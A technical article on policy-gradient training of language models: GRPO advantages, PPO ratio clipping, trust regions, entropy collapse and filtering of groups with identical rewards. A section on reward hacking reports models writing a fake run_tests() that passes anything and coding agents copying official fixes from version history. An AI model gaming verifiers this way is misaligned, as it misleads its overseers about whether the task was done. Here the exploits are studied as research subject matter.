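# Ratio clipping, trust regions and zero-variance filtering in policy-gradient training of language models

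## How sampled answers become gradients

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method is now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

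Some sampled answers do not change the model. Ratio clipping removes the gradient of any token (a word or a fragment of one) whose probability has already moved far enough in the current round of training. Zero-variance filtering discards sets of answers that all earned the same score and samples other questions instead, since those sets would produce no gradient anyway. Engineers adopted both rules to keep training stable and stop it from stalling. It is less clear how well the rules work, and even less clear what they do once a model has found a way to score points without doing the task.

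### From next-token probabilities to an update

A language model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities, and a rollout is one complete answer sampled from it during training.

Pretraining also adjusts these probabilities, by raising the log-probability of every token in a huge body of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining gives each token the same weight, whatever its quality. Reinforcement learning replaces that constant weight with one that depends on the rollout's score.

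The score, or reward, comes from a verifier, an automatic check that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against unit tests. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a very simple verifier that gives +1 for a final answer that matches and −1 for anything else. The reward is a single number for the whole rollout, so it doesn't show which reasoning steps led to a correct answer.

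The basic update goes back to an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE. For each token in each rollout, the optimiser computes the direction in parameter space that would raise the token's log-probability, multiplies it by the rollout's advantage, and averages the results:

gradient = average of [ advantage × ∇ log π(token | text so far) ]

Here π is the policy, and the advantage is the rollout's score minus a baseline. The update raises the probabilities of tokens in rollouts that scored above the baseline and lowers those of tokens in rollouts that scored below it. Because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1, any change in one token's probability is offset by an opposite change in the total probability of the other tokens at that position.

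Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, as Wang and colleagues show in a short proof. If the baseline b depends only on the text so far, its average contribution is b times the gradient of the sum of all the token probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline does change how noisy the gradient is. Without one, rewards of 1 or 0 from a verifier could only make sampled answers more likely, and the model would learn what to avoid only indirectly.

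### The group as its own baseline

For years the usual baseline came from a second neural network that predicted the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has a hard job when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another:

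advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same +1.73, including filler words and any mistake the model later corrected. Scoring the group with DAPO's rewards of +1 and −1 gives the same advantages, because the formula cancels the offset and scale of the reward.

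Implementations differ in small ways. They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on which standard deviation convention they use. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight changes +1.73 to +1.62.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more than these details because it gives rare outcomes large advantages. If one rollout in sixteen earns the reward, its advantage is 3.87. If fifteen in sixteen earn it, each of those fifteen has an advantage of only 0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, and some later variants drop the division for that reason. As the book also notes, dropping it weakens the push on questions that the model almost always fails, where a lone success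 may be the most valuable sample in the batch. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group has no effect on the policy, so some systems filter such groups out.

### Several updates on one batch

Generating the answers is the slow part of training. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes up to 70% of total training time when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and cites 15 to 20 minutes for a single round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model. To get more than one small parameter change from each round, engineers generate a large batch of answers, split it into mini-batches, and make one gradient update on each.

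The number of updates made on each batch of sampled answers varies widely. The original GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made four in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions and spreads them over 16 updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proposes generating rollouts in bulk, then making many updates on the fixed set.

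The first update changes the parameters, so every later update trains the model on answers that a slightly different model wrote. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, therefore call the remaining mini-batches off-policy data. The frozen copy that generated the batch is called the old policy. Some systems widen the gap between the old policy and the current one by generating new answers while training is still under way. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rollouts from older versions of the policy then enter later updates.

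The standard correction is the probability ratio:

ratio = π_current(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

If a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy sampled it and has probability 0.12 now, the ratio is 1.2. The current policy would choose that token 1.2 times as often in the same context, so the update weights it by 1.2. This is importance sampling, a general way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. At the first update on a batch, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. In a run with one update per batch, like the original GRPO run, the ratio therefore stays at 1 (apart from small numerical discrepancies), and limiting it has no effect.

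Zheng and colleagues argue that the token-level ratio does not perform this correction. Importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution, so they think the ratio mostly adds noise. They compute a ratio for the whole answer instead. Even if they are right, the token-level ratio still measures how much a token's probability has changed since the old policy sampled it. Ratio clipping limits this change by setting bounds around 1.

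Some limit seems necessary. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated updates on the same data often cause destructively large changes. In its tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, training with the ratio but no limit scored −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping the ratio at 0.2 on either side of 1 raised the score to 0.82. The exact gap deserves little weight, because a single task pulled the unclipped average below zero and small networks that control simulated robots are very different from language models.

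### Close to the old policy, or close to the starting point

Two different kinds of closeness come up in this field, and it is easy to mix them up.

The first is closeness to the old policy. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for an update to count as safe. An algorithm that predates clipping enforced this region directly by capping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Clipping approximates this constraint with less computation. The training loop replaces the old policy with the latest model before each new batch.

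The other kind is closeness to a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The training objective subtracts a KL penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the reference. In *DeepSeekMath* the penalty's coefficient is 0.04, and the reference model stays fixed while the old policy changes at every step. Wang and colleagues describe the frozen reference as an anchor against reward hacking, because the penalty becomes enormous if the policy starts to produce text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability.

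Limiting how much the policy changes in each batch does not limit how far it moves from the starting model over many batches. If no token's probability could grow by more than 20% per batch, a token that starts at 0.01 could still pass 0.5 after 22 batches. *DAPO* drops the reference penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. That may well be right for mathematics with a reliable answer key, but it leaves only the per-batch limit, which is measured from the latest policy rather than the starting model.

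### Entropy, collapse and stagnation

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the next-token distribution is. At one position it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take two distributions over four tokens. If each token has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one token has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.17. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, average this quantity over the positions in each answer and then over the answers, which is what a training chart of entropy usually shows.

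The difference matters because GRPO learns from contrast within a group. Sixteen rollouts that reach this position will all pick the same token about 61% of the time under the second distribution and almost never under the first. When most positions look like the second case, the sixteen answers are nearly identical.

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall into that state early in training. *DAPO* reports it in plain GRPO runs, along with groups of nearly identical answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains it as a feedback loop in which rewarding successes concentrates probability on them, so the policy explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces an ever narrower set.

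Training stagnates when it stops improving because few samples still yield a useful gradient. Stagnation is different from collapse, though the two often occur together. Collapse can cause stagnation, and so can a question set that has become too easy or was always too hard, because the answers in most groups are then all correct or all wrong.

Entropy collapse can coincide with stalled test scores, but scores can also stall without it. In one experiment in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy collapsed at around step 175 and its test score levelled off at about the same time, while a method that held entropy steady kept improving. A run with an ordinary entropy bonus also levelled off around then, although its entropy was fluctuating widely rather than collapsing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found better test results with a stronger entropy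 bonus. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose quickly and then flattened after entropy collapsed, at a lower level than in a run that held entropy near its starting value.

That is decent evidence that entropy collapse does harm, but entropy is not a reliable measure of performance. Jin and colleagues also correlated entropy with average accuracy over the course of training, and got +0.42 on AIME 2024 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that has learned the answer puts less probability on the alternatives.

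### Reward hacking

Everything so far assumes that the verifier is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when it accepts some wrong answers, called exploits. The average reward is then the share of correct answers plus the share of exploits, and training pushes up the total regardless of the mix. A policy that goes from 40% correct and 5% exploits to 30% correct and 60% exploits has doubled its reward while getting worse at the task. Reward hacking is training in which reward rises through exploits while performance on the intended task does not.

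Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a clear example from 992 programming problems. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the model's solution, but never shows the function. A model can write its own run_tests() that passes anything, and the flawed check will run it. Compiling code earns 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the flawed check earns 3 more. If sixteen rollouts on a hard problem all compile but only one passes, using a fake test function, the GRPO formula gives that rollout an advantage of 3.87, the same as a genuine solution would have received in its place.

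Such a loophole can exist without anyone planting it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in training looked up the official fix in a project's version history and copied it instead of repairing the bug.

### Two questions, and what could answer them

Do ratio clipping and zero-variance filtering prevent entropy collapse and stalled learning, and do they slow reward hacking or speed it up? Their effect on reward hacking is not obvious, because both rules use only probabilities and rewards, which don't distinguish a rare insight from a rare exploit.

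Park and colleagues derive how clipping changes entropy over one small update. Their result is exact except for terms that vanish as the step size approaches zero, but it applies to a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every token in every context, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all of them.

Ablations add or remove one technique in a real training run and compare the scores, so they test the systems that people use. Their weakness is that the effect of one technique can be hard to separate from the rest of the run. *DAPO*, for example, adds its techniques cumulatively, so the gain credited to each may depend on what was already there.

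Park and colleagues train with random rewards. If the reward is a coin flip unrelated to the answer, it does not push the policy in any direction on average, so they can attribute a steady drift in entropy to clipping.

The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from training runs with known loopholes, where researchers can count the exploits. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 such runs, varying the order of the questions, the number of rollouts per question, the learning rate and the strength of the reference penalty, but not the clipping range.

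## What ratio clipping blocks and what it lets through

Ratio clipping began as a less compute-intensive substitute for a rule backed by a proof. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) presented that proof and introduced the TRPO algorithm.

Samples from the old policy cannot show directly how well a changed policy would score, because the changed policy would write different answers. The optimiser works with a stand-in, the surrogate objective:

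surrogate = average over the old policy's samples of [ ratio × advantage ]

At the old policy, the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same gradient, so the surrogate gives the right direction. It gives no guidance on how far to go. As the policy changes, it reaches texts that the old policy rarely wrote, and the samples contain little information about what happens there. TRPO's theorem puts a ceiling on the resulting error:

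gain in performance ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence at any point in any text)

The constant C grows with the size of the advantages and with how far ahead the rewards lie. The right-hand side is zero for the old policy, so its maximum is at least zero. If each round of training picks the policy that reaches this maximum, performance never falls.

The theoretical value of C makes the steps tiny, so TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen δ. Checking the limit at every possible text is impossible, so the algorithm checks the average over sampled positions. In practice, even TRPO only approximates the procedure in the proof.

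The gap is wider for language models. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a bound for answers of finite length T with a single reward per answer. They measure distance by total variation, the amount of probability that moves between tokens. With rewards between −1 and 1, their penalty is 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any position. For a 1,000-token answer, a penalty of 0.01 would allow about 0.00007 of the probability to move at each position. A clipping range of 0.2 lets a token with probability 0.5 move by 0.1, more than a thousand times as far. The theory gives a good reason to limit updates but does not justify the particular limits engineers use.

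TRPO is also awkward to run because it needs second-order information about how the divergence curves as the parameters change. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues replaced the constraint with clipping in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs only ordinary gradient steps. They also tried a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy. The best version of the penalty scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping at 0.2. Clipping scored 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3, so the width of the range mattered about as much as the choice of method.

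### The clipped objective, case by case

For a single token with advantage A, PPO maximises

objective = min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO uses the same formula with the group-based advantage.

A token contributes to the gradient only where changing its ratio would change its objective. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, tokens in correct answers had an advantage of +1.73 and tokens in wrong answers had −0.58. Their objectives are as follows.

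| Token | Ratio | Ratio × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced (A = +1.73) | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.08 | clipped, constant | removed |
| Reinforced (A = +1.73) | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.38 | unclipped | kept |
| Suppressed (A = −0.58) | 0.7 | −0.41 | −0.46 | clipped, constant | removed |
| Suppressed (A = −0.58) | 1.3 | −0.75 | −0.70 | unclipped | kept |
| Either | 0.8 to 1.2 | same | same | no difference | kept |

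A token loses its gradient only if it has already left the range in the direction its advantage pushes it. The upper limit therefore acts only on tokens that training is reinforcing, and the lower limit only on tokens that it is suppressing. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule as a mask, a factor of 1 or 0 in front of the gradient:

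mask = 1 if A × (ratio − 1) ≤ 0 or |ratio − 1| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

gradient = mask × A × ratio × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

The mask works token by token. One answer can lose its gradient at a few positions and keep it everywhere else.

A reinforced token can have a ratio of 0.7 because all tokens share the network's parameters. An update that suppresses a phrase in a wrong answer can also make that phrase less likely in a right one. The minimum in the formula preserves the reinforced token's gradient, so its probability can recover. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that clipping without the minimum would leave such tokens stuck outside the range. They tried that version on standard control tasks and found that it performed extremely badly.

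The same minimum leaves high ratios unclipped for tokens with negative advantages. If such a token has become ten times as likely since sampling, its ratio of 10 multiplies its gradient by ten. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an auxiliary bound that some training software adds to control instability from these tokens.

The ratio appears twice in the gradient, once inside the mask and once as a multiplier that corrects for samples having come from an earlier version of the model. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed each in turn. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, and made two updates per batch. Setting the multiplier to 1 made little difference, but removing the mask made training unstable.

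The result did not hold for every algorithm Zhang and colleagues tried. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, training without the mask stayed stable for all 300 steps of the test. They attribute this stability to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. That seems plausible, and it suggests that the need for clipping depends on how large the updates would be without it.

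### Nothing to clip on the first update

Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so the mask keeps every token and the update is the plain policy gradient for any ε.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also proves that clipped and unclipped training have the same resting points. If the average unclipped gradient is zero, the first step on a batch leaves the policy unchanged, so the ratios stay at 1 and later steps on that batch don't move it either. Otherwise, small enough steps do move the policy. In the paper's experiments with exact averages, clipping was active on 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the resting point of the unclipped update. The proof does not cover the path to that point or the noise from reusing a finite batch. Both matter for language models, since engineers usually stop training well before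 the policy settles.

In a fully on-policy run, with one update per batch, every update is the first on its batch, so clipping never takes effect. Such a run can still collapse, even though its data are always fresh. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO with one update per batch improved at first on Countdown, then collapsed within 800 steps after drifting far from the starting model. With a weak reference penalty (coefficient 0.001), the reward still fell to zero at around step 900. They saw the same pattern on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

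Fresh samples remove one source of error, but a single step can still be too large, and the ratio test cannot detect this because it compares the policy with itself. The experiments do not show that on-policy training generally fails. They used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the original GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* succeeded with one update per batch and a reference penalty forty times as strong.

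Most systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate answers and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. The two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. A standard recipe recomputes the old policy's probabilities with the training engine, which makes the first ratios exactly 1. If an implementation instead divides by the inference engine's probabilities, some ratios start away from 1, and clipping can remove a gradient before any learning has happened, purely because of numerical differences. Qi and colleagues show that these ratios are most volatile for rare tokens.

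Qi and colleagues still favour the inference engine's probabilities, because those probabilities describe the policy that generated the answers. Switching to recomputed probabilities was enough to make performance collapse in one of their otherwise stable runs, which used a rule other than clipping.

### Sixteen updates on one batch

Clipping has a much larger role in *DAPO*, which makes 16 updates per rollout step. By the last update, the policy has changed fifteen times since it generated the answers, so many more ratios may have left the clipping range.

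Each answer is used in only one of those 16 updates. By then, its tokens' ratios have moved only because of updates on other answers. A token whose ratio has already passed the clipping limit in the direction of its advantage gets no gradient. A token still inside the range gets its full gradient, and clipping does not limit how far that update moves its ratio, because the answer is not used again. The original PPO algorithm made several passes over each batch, so a token pushed out of range in one pass could lose its gradient in the next.

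*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the same batch structure of 8,192 answers, 16 mini-batches and one pass, but its first reinforcement learning stage set ε to 10. In the standard formula, that puts the lower and upper limits on the ratio at −9 and 11. A ratio of two probabilities is never negative, so clipping did not limit how far a token's probability could fall, and a reinforced token could become eleven times as likely before it lost its gradient. *DeepSeek-R1* nonetheless calls the clip ratio crucial to training, so knowing that a system uses clipping tells a reader little about how many tokens it blocks.

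### Why clipping is not a trust region

A trust region limits how far the policy can move, while clipping only removes a single token's contribution to the gradient. Clipping doesn't move that token's probability back toward its old value, and gradients from other tokens in the batch can still push it further away.

Wang and colleagues prove that a token's ratio can keep moving away from 1 after clipping has removed its gradient, if the combined gradient of the other samples pushes it that way. This is not rare, because similar contexts often have similar gradients. Among one million samples from control tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, can have the same effect. With an upper limit of 1.2, they observed ratios above 4 on almost all tasks.

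Those figures come from small networks that control simulated bodies. Language-model training uses very small learning rates, often around one millionth, so its ratios may stay closer to 1. The argument still applies to language models because it requires only that samples share parameters.

Even if every sampled ratio stayed inside the clipping range, the KL divergence could still be arbitrarily large, because each ratio measures only the change in probability of the token that the old policy drew. Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the old policy draws the first. The new policy keeps that token at 0.5, raises the second to 0.499 and cuts the third to 0.001. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, but the KL divergence is 0.91. By comparison, the first PPO update on one of the robotics tasks produced a divergence of about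 0.02. Pushing the third option closer to zero makes the divergence grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever there are at least three options, and a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands.

Clipping has some theoretical support. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) accept that clipping defines no formal trust region and that an update can step arbitrarily far past the clipping range. But they also note that it fits a general framework called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement and convergence. Those guarantees apply to an idealised algorithm that solves each round's problem exactly, so they provide limited assurance for a run that takes sixteen noisy steps per round.

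*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) attributes PPO's success to the quality of the gradient signal, other stabilising techniques and the general robustness of gradient methods, rather than to strict enforcement of a trust region. One such technique is early stopping, in which the training loop measures the KL divergence on each mini-batch and skips the rest of the batch once the divergence exceeds a set limit (*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, 2026). People would have little reason to add early stopping if clipping already kept the new policy close to the old one.

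Clipping slows the policy's movement away from the old policy, but it cannot guarantee that the two stay close. Wang and colleagues conclude that clipping does restrain the policy and helps keep training stable, and the Countdown runs that became unstable without a mask support this conclusion.

### The same ratio at different probabilities

Because the limits apply to a ratio, how much a token's probability can change depends on its starting value. *DAPO* illustrates this with two tokens that training is reinforcing, at ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before it loses its gradient. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so it can rise to 0.999 without being clipped. The upper limit of 1.2 has no effect on tokens that start above 0.833.

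The two permitted moves differ greatly in size. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 adds 0.002, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 adds 0.099 and cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1 to 0.001. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the KL divergence of the second move is about two thousand times that of the first.

Li and colleagues argue that no fixed limit can suit both low-probability and high-probability tokens. Under the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 can gain only 0.016. An ε of about 5 would let it gain 0.4 in one batch, but would never limit increases for a token at 0.8, whose probability can rise by at most 0.2.

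Qi and colleagues give a sharper pair of examples, using one token that rises and one that falls:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Clipping at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, reinforced | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | blocks further increase |
| Common, suppressed | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | leaves the gradient in place |

The common token's probability changes by about nineteen times as much as the rare token's. Clipping nevertheless blocks further change to the rare token and lets the common one keep falling, because the common token's ratio of 0.81 is still just above the lower limit of 0.8.

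Total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. Clipping checks |ratio − 1| only for the one token that was drawn, so it estimates that average from a single sample, and the same policy change can pass or fail depending on the draw. When the common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the alternatives rise together from 0.01 to 0.20, and their ratios average 20. In 99 draws out of 100, the old policy picks the common token, whose ratio of 0.81 is within the limit. In the remaining draw it picks an alternative, whose ratio is typically far above the limit.

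This criticism is strong if the aim is to limit how much the next-token distribution changes. But the ratio also measures a token's effect on the probability of a complete answer. That probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so if one token becomes a hundred times as likely and nothing else changes, so does the whole answer. A limit on ratios therefore slows the rise of individual rare answers, even when each accounts for very little probability. This is a fault only if those answers should become more common.

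Measurements confirm that the upper limit mainly blocks unlikely tokens. *DAPO* reports that the blocked tokens have an average probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues found that clipped tokens typically had a probability below 0.15 when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This is partly arithmetic, since the most likely tokens cannot reach the upper limit. The measurements do not show that the blocked tokens were useful. A rare token in a correct answer may start a better method, or it may be an odd word choice that did no harm.

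### Clip-Higher

*DAPO* addresses this with Clip-Higher, which gives the two limits separate settings, ε_low and ε_high, and loosens only the upper one. ε_low stays at 0.2 and ε_high rises to 0.28, so the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.28.

*DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit because entropy collapsed in its early runs. It distinguishes "exploitation" tokens, which already have high probability under the policy, from unlikely "exploration" tokens that could lead to different answers. The old limit barely affects exploitation tokens but holds back exploration tokens. Raising it gives the probabilities of unlikely tokens more room to grow, which should keep the answers varied.

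The extra room looks trivial in one batch, as a token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Over many batches it compounds. A token that grew by the maximum each time would pass 0.5 after 16 batches, instead of the 22 it needs at 20% per batch. (This is an illustration, since clipping does not strictly cap the growth.)

The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 also slightly favours lowering a token's probability over raising it. A token that falls to 0.8 of its probability in one batch and rises by a factor of 1.2 in the next ends up at 0.96 of its original probability. An upper limit of 1.25 would return it exactly to where it began, and Clip-Higher's limit of 1.28 comes close, leaving it at 1.024.

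*DAPO* leaves the lower limit unchanged because a larger ε_low would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero faster, shrinking the set of answers the policy can still produce. The worry makes sense, because a token that the policy never samples cannot receive a positive advantage, so training cannot directly raise its probability again.

Clip-Higher keeps the limit proportional to a token's starting probability. A token at 0.01 still has far less room to rise than one at 0.5, and the upper limit still never restricts tokens that start above 0.78. Qi and colleagues dispute that the upper limit matters most, because loosening the lower limit for rare tokens sped up learning more in their tests.

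## Groups with identical rewards and the filters that discard them

Zero-variance filtering discards whole groups based only on their rewards, whereas clipping acts on single tokens based on how far their probabilities have moved.

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The advantage multiplies every token's gradient, so the group's reward gradient is exactly zero at every update on the batch, for any clipping range.

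GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, because its baseline comes from the rewards in that group. A method that compares each reward with a fixed number can still learn from eight wrong answers by making them less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) mention one such method in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

The zero advantages in groups with identical rewards do not bias the direction of the average update. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation, the average update over all the groups that sampling could produce is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the success rate, where G is the group size. This follows from Bay and Yearick's proof that subtracting the group mean equals an unbiased method up to that constant. The average includes the unanimous groups, which contribute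 zero, so the mixed groups supply all of the expected gradient.

### How often groups are unanimous

Let p be the success rate on one prompt, meaning the probability that a single rollout earns the reward. If the G rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so

probability of a unanimous group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

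| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |

Larger groups help a lot at moderate difficulty and much less at the extremes. Aphale and Liu prove in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) that, for prompts the model usually fails, there is a single success rate below which most groups contain only identical rewards. This threshold is roughly 0.69/G, where G is the group size. Doubling the group size therefore only halves the threshold, from 0.083 for groups of eight to 0.042 for groups of sixteen.

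The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average success rate underestimates the share of unanimous groups when prompts differ in difficulty. For example, Aphale and Liu calculated that 19% of groups of eight would be unanimous for a 3-billion-parameter coding model with an average success rate of 18.7%. If the model always failed on half of the problems and solved the rest 37.4% of the time, the average would be the same, but 51% of groups would be unanimous. By step 200 of training, the model's success rate had fallen to 2%, for which the formula gives 85%. Aphale and Liu calculated the 19% and 85% figures from results on test problems rather than by counting training groups.

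Bay and Yearick avoid the averaging problem by using each problem's success rate. They took 215,608 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. The formula predicted that 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen would be unanimous. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43% and 30%.

They also call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size, because the model always failed or always succeeded in its 64 attempts. That claim is too strong, because the model has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row on a problem with a true success rate of 1%. Some of those problems would produce a mixed group if the model tried often enough.

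Groups with identical rewards are at least as common in real training runs. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics with groups of eight. Only 46% of groups had mixed rewards for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 53% for a 4-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles the figures were 37% and 43%. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that about 34% of groups were mixed for a 0.6-billion-parameter model over its first 200 steps, and 44% to 49% for larger models. Most of the smallest model's identical-reward groups contained only wrong answers, while larger models had more with only correct answers.

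A prompt can also start or stop producing mixed groups as the model learns. Ellison and colleagues compare a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92. With eight rollouts per prompt, the chance of a group with identical rewards falls from 66% to 17% for the first prompt and rises from 1% to 51% for the second. *DAPO* reports that the number of all-correct prompts kept growing during training, so each batch held fewer and fewer useful groups.

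### A lone success among sixteen

In a mixed group, the advantages depend only on how many answers succeeded. Let n+ be the number of successes and n− the number of failures. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is n+/G and the standard deviation is √(n+ × n−)/G. Substituting these into the GRPO formula gives

advantage of a success = (1 − n+/G) / (√(n+ × n−)/G) = √(n−/n+)

advantage of a failure = −√(n+/n−)

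The earlier advantage of 3.87 for a lone success among sixteen is √15. When half the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a contrast between successes and failures, with weights that adapt to the success rate.

Clipping does not reduce the advantage of 3.87 because it limits only the ratio, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's concern is lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random gets four of sixteen answers right on average. If only one of the sixteen is right, the group has done worse than chance, yet that answer still gets an advantage of 3.87.

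This makes rare successes look like the main force in training, but the weight of one answer is not the weight of its group. A group of sixteen with one success has only one answer with that large advantage, while an even split has eight successes that each count for 1. Adding up the successes gives

n+ × √(n−/n+) = √(n+ × n−)

The failures add up to the same total with a minus sign. GRPO then divides by G to average over the group. Writing k for the number of successes, the whole group's update is

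update = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × (average gradient of successes − average gradient of failures)

where each answer's gradient is the direction that would make that answer more likely. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, because the factor in square brackets is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It holds exactly for any group size at the first update on a batch, where every ratio is 1, if rewards are binary and there is no reference penalty. For sixteen rollouts it gives these values:

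| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Group coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

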